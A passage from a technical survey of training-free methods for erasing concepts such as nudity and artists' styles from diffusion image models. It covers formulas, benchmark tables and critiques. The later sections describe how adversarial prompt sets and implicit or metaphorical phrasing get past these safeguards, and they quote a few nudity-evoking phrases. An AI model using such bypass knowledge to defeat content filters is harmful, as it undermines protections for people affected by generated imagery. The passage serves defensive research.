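To find the tokens that evoke the unwanted concept, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far that average lies from the concept's subspace. If the distance grows, the missing token was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE flags a token when the distance measured without it is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

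Suppose a prompt has three tokens in a two-dimensional space, with the concept along the first axis: "nude" at (0.9, 0.1), "woman" at (0.3, 0.5) and "portrait" at (0.1, 0.7). Without "nude", the average is (0.2, 0.6), which is 0.6 from the axis. The distances without "woman" and without "portrait" are 0.4 and 0.3. SAFREE flags "nude", because 0.6 is well above the mean of the other two distances, and passes the other tokens. Since the test only compares tokens within one prompt, it can flag a token in a harmless prompt. It can also miss a prompt in which every token contributes equally to the concept, because the distances are then equal.

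SAFREE replaces each flagged token's embedding with a projected one:

p_proj = P_I (I − P_C) p

Here p is the original embedding. P_I projects onto the space spanned by the averages from the previous step, which keeps the result close to the rest of the prompt. In the example these averages span the whole plane, so P_I changes nothing and "nude" moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 0.1). In a real model they span only part of the space, so P_I can bring back a little of what the first projection removed. Yoon and colleagues aim for a result at a right angle to the concept, but the formula doesn't quite guarantee it.

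They also tried replacing each flagged token with an empty placeholder. This made ordinary images slightly worse but lowered the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks from 59.7% to 51.2%. Much of the concept was probably still reaching the U-Net through tokens that SAFREE had not flagged, since CLIP's text encoder mixes the meaning of earlier words into later ones.

The last step decides how long the filter stays on:

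t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The more the projection changes the prompt, the larger t′ becomes, and SAFREE uses the filtered embedding for t′ steps, rounded to a whole number. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, SAFREE always filters between 5 and 9 steps, presumably the first steps of the run, when the composition forms. For the remaining steps, the U-Net receives the original embedding, including the unwanted words.

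During the filtered steps, SAFREE also compares the U-Net's features under the original and filtered embeddings, and weakens the broad, low-frequency features that the filter has strengthened. The U-Net therefore processes the unfiltered prompt during these steps too, so SAFREE in its full form doesn't keep the concept out of the activations at any step. With this extra processing, SAFREE takes about as long per image as SLD (in one test, 9.85 seconds for SAFREE, 9.82 for SLD and 6.78 for a model with edited weights).

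SAFREE does change the output. Yoon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify which of five artists each picture imitated. It named Van Gogh for 95% of the unmodified model's Van Gogh imitations and 35% of those made with SAFREE, while guessing would give 20%. For the other artists, its accuracy fell from 95% to 85% with SAFREE.

Filtering embeddings can also catch adversarial prompts that a word blacklist may miss. Many of these prompts look like gibberish, but the text encoder still maps them into the same space as ordinary text. Yoon and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell prompts lie closer to the nudity subspace than everyday captions do. Many attacks still get through, as *What adversarial prompts recover from guarded models* describes.

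### Subtracting a concept inside cross-attention

In *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) intervene one stage later. In a cross-attention layer, the keys mostly determine where in the image a word acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. Their method, AdaVD, changes the values but not the keys.

AdaVD first runs the name of the target concept through the text encoder and the layer's value matrix. This gives a target vector t. For each token in the user's prompt, with value vector v, AdaVD then computes

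v′ = v − δ · (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) · t

where ⟨t, v⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors. If δ is 1, the formula removes exactly the part of v that lies along t. The computation takes place at every cross-attention layer and every step, for all tokens except the marker at the start of the prompt.

The factor δ is a gate that depends on how closely v and t agree. For objects, art styles and celebrities, Wang and colleagues use

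δ = 2 / (1 + exp(−100 · (cos(t, v) − 0.93)))

The gate is steep. It is about 1.9 at a cosine of 0.96, 1 at 0.93, and 0.09 at 0.90. "Mickey" has a cosine of 0.65 with "Snoopy", so a prompt for Mickey Mouse passes through almost unchanged when Snoopy is the target.

This makes AdaVD much more precise than guidance. When Wang and colleagues removed Snoopy, they used FID to measure how much the images of Mickey Mouse changed from those of the unmodified model. The FID was 5.72 under AdaVD and 48.12 under SLD, where lower is better. For Snoopy prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 28.5 to 20.3 under AdaVD but only to 27.8 under SLD.

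The same gate limits what AdaVD can remove. If a word or phrase evokes the target but its value vector has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with t, AdaVD removes less than a tenth of that vector's component along t.

### Sparing what the target shares with other concepts

The target vector contains more than the target. The vector for a celebrity includes features common to all faces, and the vector for Snoopy includes features common to cartoon characters. Subtracting along t therefore removes some of what other concepts need. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to avoid this with a method called CARE. They collect the value vectors of M concepts to be kept, usually six, as the rows of a matrix B, and replace t with a new direction:

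d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The matrix BᵀB/M is large in directions that the kept concepts use heavily. Multiplying t by the inverse shrinks its components in those directions and leaves the ones specific to the target. γ controls the strength of this protection. As γ grows, the direction of d gets closer to that of t, and CARE turns into AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d loses every component that the kept concepts span.

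Suppose that value vectors had only two numbers and that the prompt names the target exactly, so that t = v = (0.8, 0.6). There is one kept concept, (0, 1), and γ is 0.1. The first number then stands for what is peculiar to the target and the second for what it shares with the kept concept. The matrix in brackets has 0.1 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives

d = (0.8 / 0.1, 0.6 / 1.1) ≈ (8, 0.55)

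With δ = 1, plain subtraction along t leaves (0, 0). CARE subtracts (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) · d ≈ (0.84, 0.06) and leaves (−0.04, 0.54), which removes almost all of the peculiar part and keeps most of the shared part.

The length of d doesn't affect the result, because the formula divides by ⟨d, d⟩, but the gate δ affects it a lot. With AdaVD's settings, δ is almost exactly 2 when t and v coincide. Plain subtraction then leaves (−0.80, −0.60), which is the target's vector with the sign reversed, and CARE leaves (−0.87, 0.49). CARE uses the same gate formula and follows AdaVD's experimental protocol, so it probably overshoots in the same way. Upman and colleagues prove that their update is the smallest change that reduces the value vector's component along d by the desired amount, but the proof assumes a gate between 0 and 1.

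A reversed vector may work very well for keeping Snoopy out of a picture, but it still carries a trace of Snoopy, since a classifier trained on these activations could recognise the reversed direction as easily as the original.

The next table shows the results of targeting Van Gogh's style. The first column of figures gives the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts, where lower means stronger suppression. The other columns give the FID for prompts that name other artists. The figures for SLD, SAFREE and AdaVD come from Wang and colleagues.

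| Method | Van Gogh (CLIP score) | Picasso (FID) | Monet (FID) | Warhol (FID) | Caravaggio (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 29.2 | – | – | – | – |
| SLD | 27.5 | 104.0 | 109.1 | 103.9 | 119.3 |
| SAFREE | 25.8 | 130.4 | 128.7 | 127.7 | 134.5 |
| AdaVD | 24.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 23.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

SAFREE changes the other artists' pictures even more than SLD does, which is consistent with a detector that can flag tokens in harmless prompts. Moving to the value vectors brings the big improvement, and CARE adds a smaller one.

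CARE's results depend on the value of γ and the contents of the bank. In a test on the actor Bruce Lee, γ values of 0.05 and 0.10 left the CLIP score at about 30, so the erasure failed. At 0.20 the score dropped to 17.2, and larger values hardly changed it. In this test γ behaved more like a switch than the continuous control Upman and colleagues describe. Filling the bank with people who resemble the target weakened the erasure, because the bank then protected some of what makes the target recognisable.

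Some CLIP scores in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with better preservation. When Snoopy was the target, CARE reduced the score for SpongeBob prompts from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it at about 27.3. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary and rely on FID, which improved slightly, from 8.6 to 7.4. But if the images had barely changed, their CLIP scores shouldn't have dropped so much.

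### Which route these methods cut

SAFREE, AdaVD and CARE all weaken the prompt's influence on the image. The rest of the U-Net, including the layers that turn noise into skin or brushstrokes, works as before. AdaVD and CARE also leave the keys unchanged, so at the first step, the first cross-attention layer computes the same attention map as in the unmodified model. This map still marks where the target's name would have affected the image. The changed values alter the image features that later layers receive, so the maps in those layers can differ.

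SLD depends on the U-Net's prediction of the unwanted content, whereas SAFREE relies only on how the text encoder represents the unwanted terms. SAFREE would compute the same projection for a U-Net trained without any nude images. A working text filter is therefore no evidence of whether the U-Net has kept the concept.

A text filter can be bypassed if something else leads the U-Net to the concept. If generation starts from an existing image, the U-Net receives information that no text filter touches (see *When a recovered image shows retained knowledge*). The model's own associations, such as the one between "japanese body" and nudity, can also lead to the concept. A filter can block a harmless-looking phrase only if it identifies the phrase as leading to the concept.

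### A concept is more than its name

This last problem affects every method that defines a concept by a list of words. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a concept occupies a region of the text space and that a keyword is only one point in it. They found that a model still generated a concept with high probability after they added noise to the concept's text embedding. A user can also ask for Barack Obama as "the first Black U.S. president", or for a banana as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love".

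Synonyms are the easiest case for a subspace method, because their embeddings share a lot with those of the listed terms and the projection removes the shared part. Metaphors and indirect descriptions are harder. In the banana example, no single word has much to do with bananas, and the meaning comes only from the combination. SAFREE checks each token's contribution separately, so it may find nothing to flag.

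Pham and colleagues measured the effect on Mario, the video-game character, using AP, a weight edit based on fine-tuning. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled him. The rating was 12.7% of the maximum on their general test prompts but 38.1% on prompts that evoked Mario without naming him. Training the edit on twenty varied prompts, instead of just the name, lowered the second figure only to 33.8%. These results concern weight edits, but a filter that relies on a keyword list has the same weakness, and it has no change to the image network as a backup.

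Ordinary art vocabulary can indirectly prompt nudity. *ForceForget* (2026) tests erasure methods with artists' names and with phrases such as "full body concept art illustration", which can lead Stable Diffusion to generate sexual images. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that highly implicit prompts can still get past SAFREE. *TEA* (2026) says the same of projection methods in general, and adds that they require extra computation on every request.

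Wang and colleagues, however, show images from which AdaVD removed rain and fog that the prompts didn't mention, so a value vector can contain an association that the prompt doesn't state. They present these images as illustrations and don't measure how often this works.

Adding more keywords covers more ways of reaching the concept, but it also removes more of what neighbouring concepts need. Pham and colleagues point out that "man" and "woman" overlap heavily in the text space, so erasing one damages the other.

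### Widening the subspace

In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) try to widen the subspace without this damage. Their method, PARSE, searches the model for whatever leads to the concept and protects everything else.

For each token in the text encoder's vocabulary, PARSE runs the U-Net on a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and records the difference between the noise predictions with and without text. It then ranks the tokens by how closely this difference matches the target's. Two words can therefore count as neighbours because they steer the image the same way, even if their text embeddings differ. PARSE then uses CLIP to check images made from the top candidates and drops tokens that are merely related to the target from the list, so "fruit" stays available when the target is "apple".

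The value vectors of the remaining tokens define the directions to erase, E, and the rest of the vocabulary defines the directions to keep, R. PARSE first removes from E whatever R already contains, then makes the resulting directions perpendicular to one another and of length 1, and projects every value vector with

P = I − EEᵀ

This is close to CARE with γ near zero, but with several target directions and a much larger bank, which Saha and colleagues say averages about 40,000 concepts. A value vector has far fewer than 40,000 entries, so the formula works only if R contains a reduced set of directions. Otherwise R would span the whole space and leave nothing to erase.

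In the third stage, PARSE runs a textual-inversion search against the newly guarded model to find triggers that the vocabulary search missed. If it finds a strong trigger that points outside both E and R, it adds the trigger's direction to E and repeats the search, up to five times.

The table gives the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first four columns of figures show the share of prompts that still produced nudity. CCE is an attack that searches directly for an embedding, as textual inversion does. FID and the CLIP score come from 5,000 images made from everyday captions. FID measures image quality here, so it isn't zero for the unmodified model.

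| Method | Direct prompts | CCE | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 65.2% | 84.9% | 82.2% | 89.9% | 14.23 | 31.36 |
| AdaVD | 2.1% | 86.3% | 71.9% | 70.4% | 15.51 | 30.82 |
| PARSE | 2.1% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 14.24 | 31.30 |

With ordinary prompts, AdaVD and PARSE appear equally effective. Under attack, AdaVD gives little or no protection, which is the clearest evidence here that one direction derived from a name covers only a small part of the concept. PARSE restores most of the protection that AdaVD loses, with almost no measured damage to unrelated images. The damage was also small when the target was Van Gogh (FID 14.30) or garbage trucks (14.42). The everyday captions used for these scores rarely come close to the erased concept, so the scores would not reflect most damage to related concepts. Saha and colleagues therefore also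 tested the concepts in the protected bank, and report that PARSE preserved them better than the methods they compared it with.

The figure for CCE should be read with some caution, because PARSE prepares for that attack with a search of the same kind. Without the third stage, CCE succeeded 24% of the time. But the third stage also reduced the success rate of UnlearnDiff from 27% to 5.4% and that of Ring-A-Bell from 20% to 2.7%. Both of those attacks use prompts, so the benefit extends beyond the attack that PARSE prepares for.

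PARSE's preparation takes a lot of compute for a training-free method. Indexing the vocabulary takes about 4.9 hours on several high-end GPUs, once per model, and each new concept takes another 10.7 minutes. PARSE is also close to a weight edit, because it applies the same P to every prompt and anyone could multiply P into the value matrix W_V and save the result as a new model. Saha and colleagues call the outcome an edited model. No fixed matrix can reproduce AdaVD's gate, because it depends on the prompt.

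Each trigger that PARSE finds is an embedding that could still lead the guarded model to draw the concept. The search stops after five rounds, or earlier if it finds no strong new trigger. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of this search, and a stronger one might find more triggers.

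## Editing activations and latents during generation

Some training-free interventions leave the prompt unchanged and edit either the activations inside the U-Net or the latent passed from one denoising step to the next. Unlike text filters, which work only if they can detect the concept in the prompt, these methods can catch a concept the prompt doesn't name, as long as it appears in the activations or latent they edit.

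### Directions in h-space

Researchers call the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, its narrowest layer, *h-space*. Directions in this space often correspond to visible attributes. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, adding a certain difference vector to a face's bottleneck activations makes the face smile.

The usual way to apply a direction is Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), which Kwon, Jeong and Uh introduced in 2022. It exploits the fact that the sampler uses each noise prediction twice, once to estimate the finished image and once to put some noise back for the next step:

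z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ

Here P_t is the estimate of the finished image, D_t is the noise added back, and ᾱ_t measures how much of the image has emerged at step t, from near 0 at the start to near 1 at the end. Asyrp adds the direction Δh_t to the bottleneck activations h_t and runs the remaining layers to get a second noise prediction. It uses this edited prediction in P_t and the original one in D_t.

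The asymmetry is necessary because a change in the noise prediction moves the two terms in opposite directions. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.50, ᾱ_{t−1} is 0.52, and the edit raises one number in the noise prediction by 0.10. This lowers the corresponding number in the next latent by 0.072 through P_t. If D_t also used the edited prediction, it would raise that number by 0.069, and the two changes would nearly cancel.

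These edits leave the model's weights unchanged. Adding a vector at the bottleneck changes the input to the later layers, which already turn one pattern of activations into a smile and another into a closed mouth. The vector moves the input from one pattern towards the other.

*Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) presents one of several ways to find a direction. The method generates images from a prompt that specifies gender, then shortens the prompt to "a photo of a face". With the model frozen, it adds a vector c to the bottleneck activations and adjusts c until the model reconstructs the original images as well as possible. Because the shortened prompt no longer specifies gender, c has to encode it. The method uses the same vector at every step, and the paper applies such vectors to balance gender and to make images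 safer.

Unsupervised methods instead search for directions along which the activations vary most, or to which the output is most sensitive. Someone then has to interpret each direction. *SCALEX* (2025) avoids this by recording bottleneck vectors while the model processes known prompts, so each vector comes with a description.

In *Latent Directions*, López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024) edit the initial noise z_T and leave the U-Net's activations unchanged. They generated 50 images each of men and women with SD-XL, saved the unfinished latents at step 25, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier provides a direction d, and each new image starts from z_T + 10 · d. For "a photo of a doctor", the share of women rose from 0% to 52% of 100 images. The same direction shifted the share by only 8 percentage points for firefighters, 3 for engineers and 2 for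 librarians. López Olmos and colleagues hope to find better directions for these professions, but a direction that separates two groups of latents doesn't always control what the model generates.

### Replacing activations: ActErase

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, edit the feed-forward layers, which follow the attention layers and process each location in the image separately. Their preparation takes about five minutes per concept:

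1. GPT-4 writes ten captions that contain the concept and then rewrites each one without it.
2. The model runs on both versions, and the program records the activations in every feed-forward layer.
3. The program gives each activation an importance score for the harmless captions, I_s, and another for the captions with the concept, I_t. The scores take the layer's weights into account.
4. A mask M selects the activations for which I_s ≥ τ and I_s < I_t, where τ is a threshold.

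During generation, ActErase takes the current activations x_t of each feed-forward layer and passes on

x_p = M ⊙ x_avg + (1 − M) ⊙ x_t

where x_avg is the average recorded with the harmless captions and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The selected activations get their harmless average, and the others stay as they were. This happens in all feed-forward layers at every step. (By the printed condition, a larger τ should select fewer activations. In the experiments a larger τ replaced more of them, so τ probably sets the share to replace.)

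In the nudity test, Sun and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. They measured FID and CLIP score on 30,000 everyday captions. All the baselines except AdaVD edit the model's weights.

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 665 | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 123 | 18.23 | 31.03 |
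| UCE | 182 | 17.52 | 31.35 |
| ConceptPrune | 33 | 17.50 | 30.32 |
| TRCE | 18 | 17.16 | 30.93 |
| STEREO | 9 | 25.96 | 29.02 |
| AdaVD | 582 | 163.12 | 14.96 |
| ActErase | 6 | 16.65 | 30.42 |

ActErase matches or beats the best weight edits on nudity, with little damage to ordinary images. The most informative comparison is with ConceptPrune, which permanently sets neurons in the same feed-forward layers to zero. ActErase replaces the activations with plausible values instead, and this worked better.

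The AdaVD row is not credible. A CLIP score of 15 means the images have almost nothing to do with their captions, yet in Saha and colleagues' tests AdaVD did only slightly worse than the unmodified model on everyday captions. A faulty setup is a likelier explanation than the one Sun and colleagues give, which is that AdaVD's projection harms common concepts.

The average attack success rate across I2P and six sets of adversarial prompts was 0.60% for ActErase, 1.25% for TRCE and 1.27% for STEREO. Sun and colleagues calculate this rate relative to the nude images the unmodified model generates, so it isn't comparable with the absolute rates in other papers. They used ready-made prompts for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, so those results show little about how well ActErase would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

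In tests on artists' styles, a classifier's top five predictions included Van Gogh for 10% of Van Gogh prompts, down from 96%, and Picasso for 30% of Picasso prompts, down from 100%. TRCE did about equally well, at 12% for Van Gogh and 34% for Picasso.

The results for objects are more mixed. ActErase reduced a classifier's accuracy on the target to 4.2% of its original level for churches and 0.2% for garbage trucks, but only to 22.2% for chain saws. In the four main tests, it preserved 78% to 85% of the original accuracy on other objects, while TRCE preserved 92% to 97%. When the target was a cassette player, ActErase preserved only 38.5%.

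### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Training the autoencoder takes substantial work, but the diffusion model's weights stay fixed, so the intervention still counts as training-free.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on activations from a single cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find the features for a concept c, they compare each feature's average activation μ on images with and without the concept:

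score(i) = μ(i, with c) / Σ_j μ(j, with c) − μ(i, without c) / Σ_j μ(j, without c)

The sums run over all features, and SAeUron calculates the scores separately for each step. Most features score close to zero, and SAeUron selects the few with high scores.

During generation, the autoencoder sits between two blocks of the U-Net. It turns the U-Net's activation vector at each location into a set of feature values, where f_i is the value of feature i. Wherever a selected feature i is more active than its average over the validation data, SAeUron replaces its value with

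f_i′ = γ · μ(i, with c) · f_i

where γ is a negative number. It then turns the features back into ordinary activations for the next block. If the feature's average on images of the concept is 2, its current value is 3 and γ is −1, the new value is −6.

SAeUron makes the feature negative instead of setting it to zero. In the usual design, features can't be negative, so the autoencoder never learned how to decode a value such as −6. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. When they suppressed horses with SAeUron or a related method, weak multipliers left parts of the horse in the picture and strong ones produced severe artifacts. The edited activations also covered a wider range than the model normally produces.

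Cassano and colleagues therefore use the autoencoder only as a detector. Their method, patch embedding replacement, marks the locations in a layer where a horse feature is unusually active and overwrites the activations at each one with those from a random unmarked location in the same image. Everything it passes on therefore comes from the model's own computation. The method scored up to 95.33% on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that measures both erasure of the target and preservation of other objects and styles. Cassano and colleagues report this as an improvement of 3.82% over the best earlier autoencoder method for objects. Their method also doesn't require a search for a suitable γ for every concept. If the detector marks the entire image, however, the method has nothing to copy and uses random noise instead.

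### Optimising the latent: EGLOCE

EGLOCE leaves the activations alone and edits the latent. Ahn and colleagues define two *energies*, numbers that the program tries to make small. The repulsion energy E_rep is the estimated image's CLIP similarity to the unwanted concept. The retention energy E_ret is its similarity to the user's prompt with a minus sign, so lowering it keeps the image close to the request. At each chosen step, EGLOCE takes the latent z_t and repeats this update three times:

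z_t ← z_t − 10 · ∇E_rep − 5 · ∇E_ret

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which measures how the energy changes with each number in the latent. If a number is 0.80 and its two gradients are 0.02 and −0.01, one update gives 0.80 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.65. The sampler then continues from the revised latent. EGLOCE updates the latent in the middle of the run because early changes can cause artifacts and late ones have little effect.

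Ahn and colleagues tested EGLOCE on nudity, artists' styles and objects, always combined with another method. The baselines were ESD, SLD, SAFREE and RECE, a closed-form weight edit. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 39.6% | 55.7% | 91.2% | 18.77 | 30.79 |
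| SLD and EGLOCE | 37.4% | 51.9% | 89.2% | 17.40 | 31.56 |
| RECE | 14.1% | 12.7% | 55.7% | 15.07 | 30.95 |
| RECE and EGLOCE | 9.2% | 2.5% | 48.9% | 13.65 | 31.56 |
| SAFREE | 10.6% | 16.5% | 52.9% | 17.12 | 30.90 |
| SAFREE and EGLOCE | 8.4% | 12.7% | 49.6% | 16.26 | 31.60 |

The gains are modest except on Ring-A-Bell with RECE, and SAFREE may not gain anything. The paper's appendix repeats the SAFREE experiment with the same default strengths and one of the two default intervals, and the combination scores 10.6%, 16.5% and 52.9%, exactly what SAFREE scores alone in the main table. The better CLIP scores aren't independent evidence of quality, because EGLOCE directly optimises the similarity they measure.

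EGLOCE made little difference to the removal of artists' styles. GPT-5.1 recognised every Van Gogh imitation made with SLD, with or without EGLOCE, and adding EGLOCE to ESD raised the share recognised from 20% to 25%. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which captures what a picture shows much better than its brushwork. For objects, the results depended on the baseline. Adding EGLOCE lowered the share of recognisable churches from 90% to 70% with SLD but left it at 60% with SAFREE.

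They also describe a more basic weakness. Tiny changes to an image can lower its CLIP similarity to the concept without a visible difference. Such changes may also fool the classifier that judges the final image. In some cases, a lower attack success rate could therefore mean that the classifier missed nudity that is still there.

### Inspecting the unfinished image: Concept Corrector

*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only when the unwanted concept begins to appear. It checks for the concept after steps 10 and 30 of 50. The unfinished latent is too noisy to judge, so the method decodes an estimate of the finished image, which a vision-language model checks for the concept. If the concept isn't detected, generation continues exactly as in the unmodified model.

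If it finds the concept, the program changes the cross-attention layers for the remaining steps:

output = (1 − M) · Attention(z_t, p) + M · Attention(z_t, p_n)

Here p is the user's prompt and p_n describes a replacement, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing". After the first check, the mask M covers only the regions whose features match the concept. After the second check, it covers the whole image, since little time is left to correct the image. A scaling factor in the attention to p_n stops the marker at the start of the text from taking most of the weight.

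Because the check is applied to the image, it can catch a prompt like "A woman looking seductive", which doesn't mention nudity. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 2.1 images in which a detector found the concept. For nudity and shocking content, Meng and colleagues picked the I2P prompts that gave the worst results in the unmodified model.

| Method | Nudity | Shock | Bird | Couch | Van Gogh | Monet | CLIP score |
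|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 61.5% | 95.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 31.73 |
| SLD (Max) | 3.5% | 42.0% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 28.91 |
| SAFREE | 14.0% | 43.5% | 73.5% | 58.5% | 30.5% | 31.0% | 30.89 |
| Concept Corrector | 4.0% | 37.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 30.81 |

Its advantage is largest for birds and couches, where guidance and text filtering do poorly. Shocking content remains difficult, perhaps because it covers many different things.

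In Concept Corrector's timing experiments, content became fixed quickly. With a single check after 10 steps and the regional correction, 12.0% of the images still contained nudity. The figure rose to 22.0% with a check after 20 steps, 40.0% after 30 and 53.5% after 40. A check at the very start did not help (58.0% still contained nudity), because the concept was not yet visible. Concept Corrector can therefore intervene only after the model has begun to generate the concept.

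### Whether a feature causes the content

Researchers often present directions and features as evidence, of varying strength, that they have found where a concept is located. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the bottleneck activations for different artists' images form separate clusters, even when the images are very noisy. This shows that h-space carries information about style, but the model might not use that information to generate the image. SAeUron's score has the same limitation, since it only measures which features are active when the concept is present.

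Changing the activations is a better test. If adding a direction produces a smile, that is good evidence that the direction causes it, particularly if the rest of the face stays the same. If suppressing a feature removes a horse, the evidence is weaker, because any intervention that badly damages the picture might also remove the horse. Cassano and colleagues report artifacts that make this a real concern for the autoencoder methods. Their replacement method avoids the damage and shows that the marked locations matter, but it leaves open whether the feature itself produces the horse.

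As a control, Sun and colleagues compared masks that replaced the same share of activations but selected them differently. Choosing the activations with the largest relative difference between the two kinds of caption left an attack success rate of 16.59%, against 1.9% for the standard mask, and also damaged ordinary images more (FID 27.27 against 16.65). So damage alone doesn't explain ActErase's success, and the activations that differ most with the concept are not the most important for drawing it.

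Showing that a feature causes a concept to appear is little evidence that suppressing the feature removes the concept from the model. Cywiński and Deja criticise fine-tuning methods for only masking concepts, but their own method, SAeUron, also masks them by design. Like SLD, it depends on knowledge the model retains, because the autoencoder can suppress a horse feature only after earlier layers have used their weights to compute it. Those weights stay intact, so the intervention can be undone, and *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) lists this reversibility among the advantages of steering activations.

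These methods come closer than guidance to removing a concept from the activations during generation, because they overwrite some of the activations that carry it, though only at the layers they edit. The prompt still enters the U-Net unchanged, and earlier layers still respond to it. To find out whether the concept is gone from later layers, researchers would have to train a new classifier on those layers' activations with the intervention switched on.

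### Where the edits break down

Activations rarely encode only one concept. When Sun and colleagues used ActErase against violence, self-harm, sexual content and shocking images together, the model almost stopped generating people. It produced I2P images that were flagged as violent 8.5% of the time and as sexual 3.1% of the time, compared with 40.1% and 54.5% for an unguarded model. Part of the drop must come from the missing people, because a picture without people can't show a naked or injured person. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate concepts better, but Cassano and colleagues note that without labelled training data a concept can still be spread over many features. SAEmnesia, a follow-up to SAeUron, uses labels to tie each concept to a single feature.

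When an edit changes only one part of the network, the other parts can also bring the concept back. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, the U-Net's bottleneck determines most of the high-level content but doesn't fully specify the image. Skip connections carry features around the bottleneck. When Sun and colleagues applied the same kind of replacement to the cross-attention layers, NudeNet found 206 exposed body parts, compared with 6 when they applied it to the feed-forward layers.

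The same problem arises when an edit covers only some of the steps. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes Asyrp as editing activations in the early steps and leaving the rest unedited. This makes sense for adding a smile, because high-level content forms in those early steps, according to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023). It is risky for suppression, because the remaining steps follow the original prompt. Sun and colleagues got their best results by replacing activations throughout the run, and Ahn and colleagues had to continue into the middle and later steps to remove small remnants.

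Directions also don't carry over from one model to another. Many newer models replace the U-Net with a *diffusion transformer*, whose blocks all have the same width, so there is no bottleneck and no h-space in the original sense. Both designs have feed-forward layers, so Sun and colleagues could apply ActErase to Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. The reported rate of nudity fell from 7.14% to 0.34%. Although the procedure worked on the new model, masks and averages recorded in Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not fit its layers. The effect on image quality is hard to judge because the unmodified model's FID in this test was 71.38, far worse than the 17.00 they measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

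## What adversarial prompts recover from guarded models

Red-teaming a guarded model means leaving the intervention running and searching for prompts that still produce the unwanted concept. Researchers can change only the text, so these tests are evidence about whether any prompt can still produce the concept. Most published tests use nudity, for which standard prompt sets and the NudeNet detector are available.

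### The prompt sets

I2P is the mildest test, because its prompts come from ordinary users. Ring-A-Bell optimises prompts in CLIP's representation space, without access to the image model. MMA-Diffusion finds prompts through a similar search, and most of them avoid naming nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk (UnlearnDiff in some papers) adapts I2P prompts using the diffusion model's internals. P4D automatically optimises prompts to get past existing safeguards. MJA uses metaphors that evoke harmful scenes without naming them.

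"UnlearnDiffAtk" and "P4D" can each refer either to an attack that can be run against a new model or to a fixed list of prompts from an earlier run. The results depend heavily on which is used.

### A comparison on nudity

*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences on four of these sets. The paper's own method, also called EraseFlow, edits the model's weights by fine-tuning for about three minutes, so that a prompt for nudity follows the denoising path of the prompt "fully dressed". The table gives attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured with NudeNet.

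| Method | Type | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | – | 93.66% | 59.49% | 55.20% | 100% |
| SAFREE | Training-free | 21.83% | 22.78% | 37.80% | 85.59% |
| UCE | Weight edit | 19.71% | 10.12% | 37.80% | 87.28% |
| ESD | Weight edit | 13.30% | 13.92% | 11.00% | 78.81% |
| AdvUnlearn | Weight edit with adversarial training | 1.40% | 1.20% | 0.00% | 16.94% |
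| EraseFlow | Weight edit | 2.80% | 0.00% | 0.60% | 33.89% |
| EraseFlow and SAFREE | Both | 2.10% | 0.00% | 0.60% | 24.57% |

SAFREE blocks most of the I2P prompts but very few of the UnlearnDiffAtk ones. UCE, which changes the weights, gets almost the same results. So in this test a weight edit isn't automatically harder to get around than a training-free intervention.

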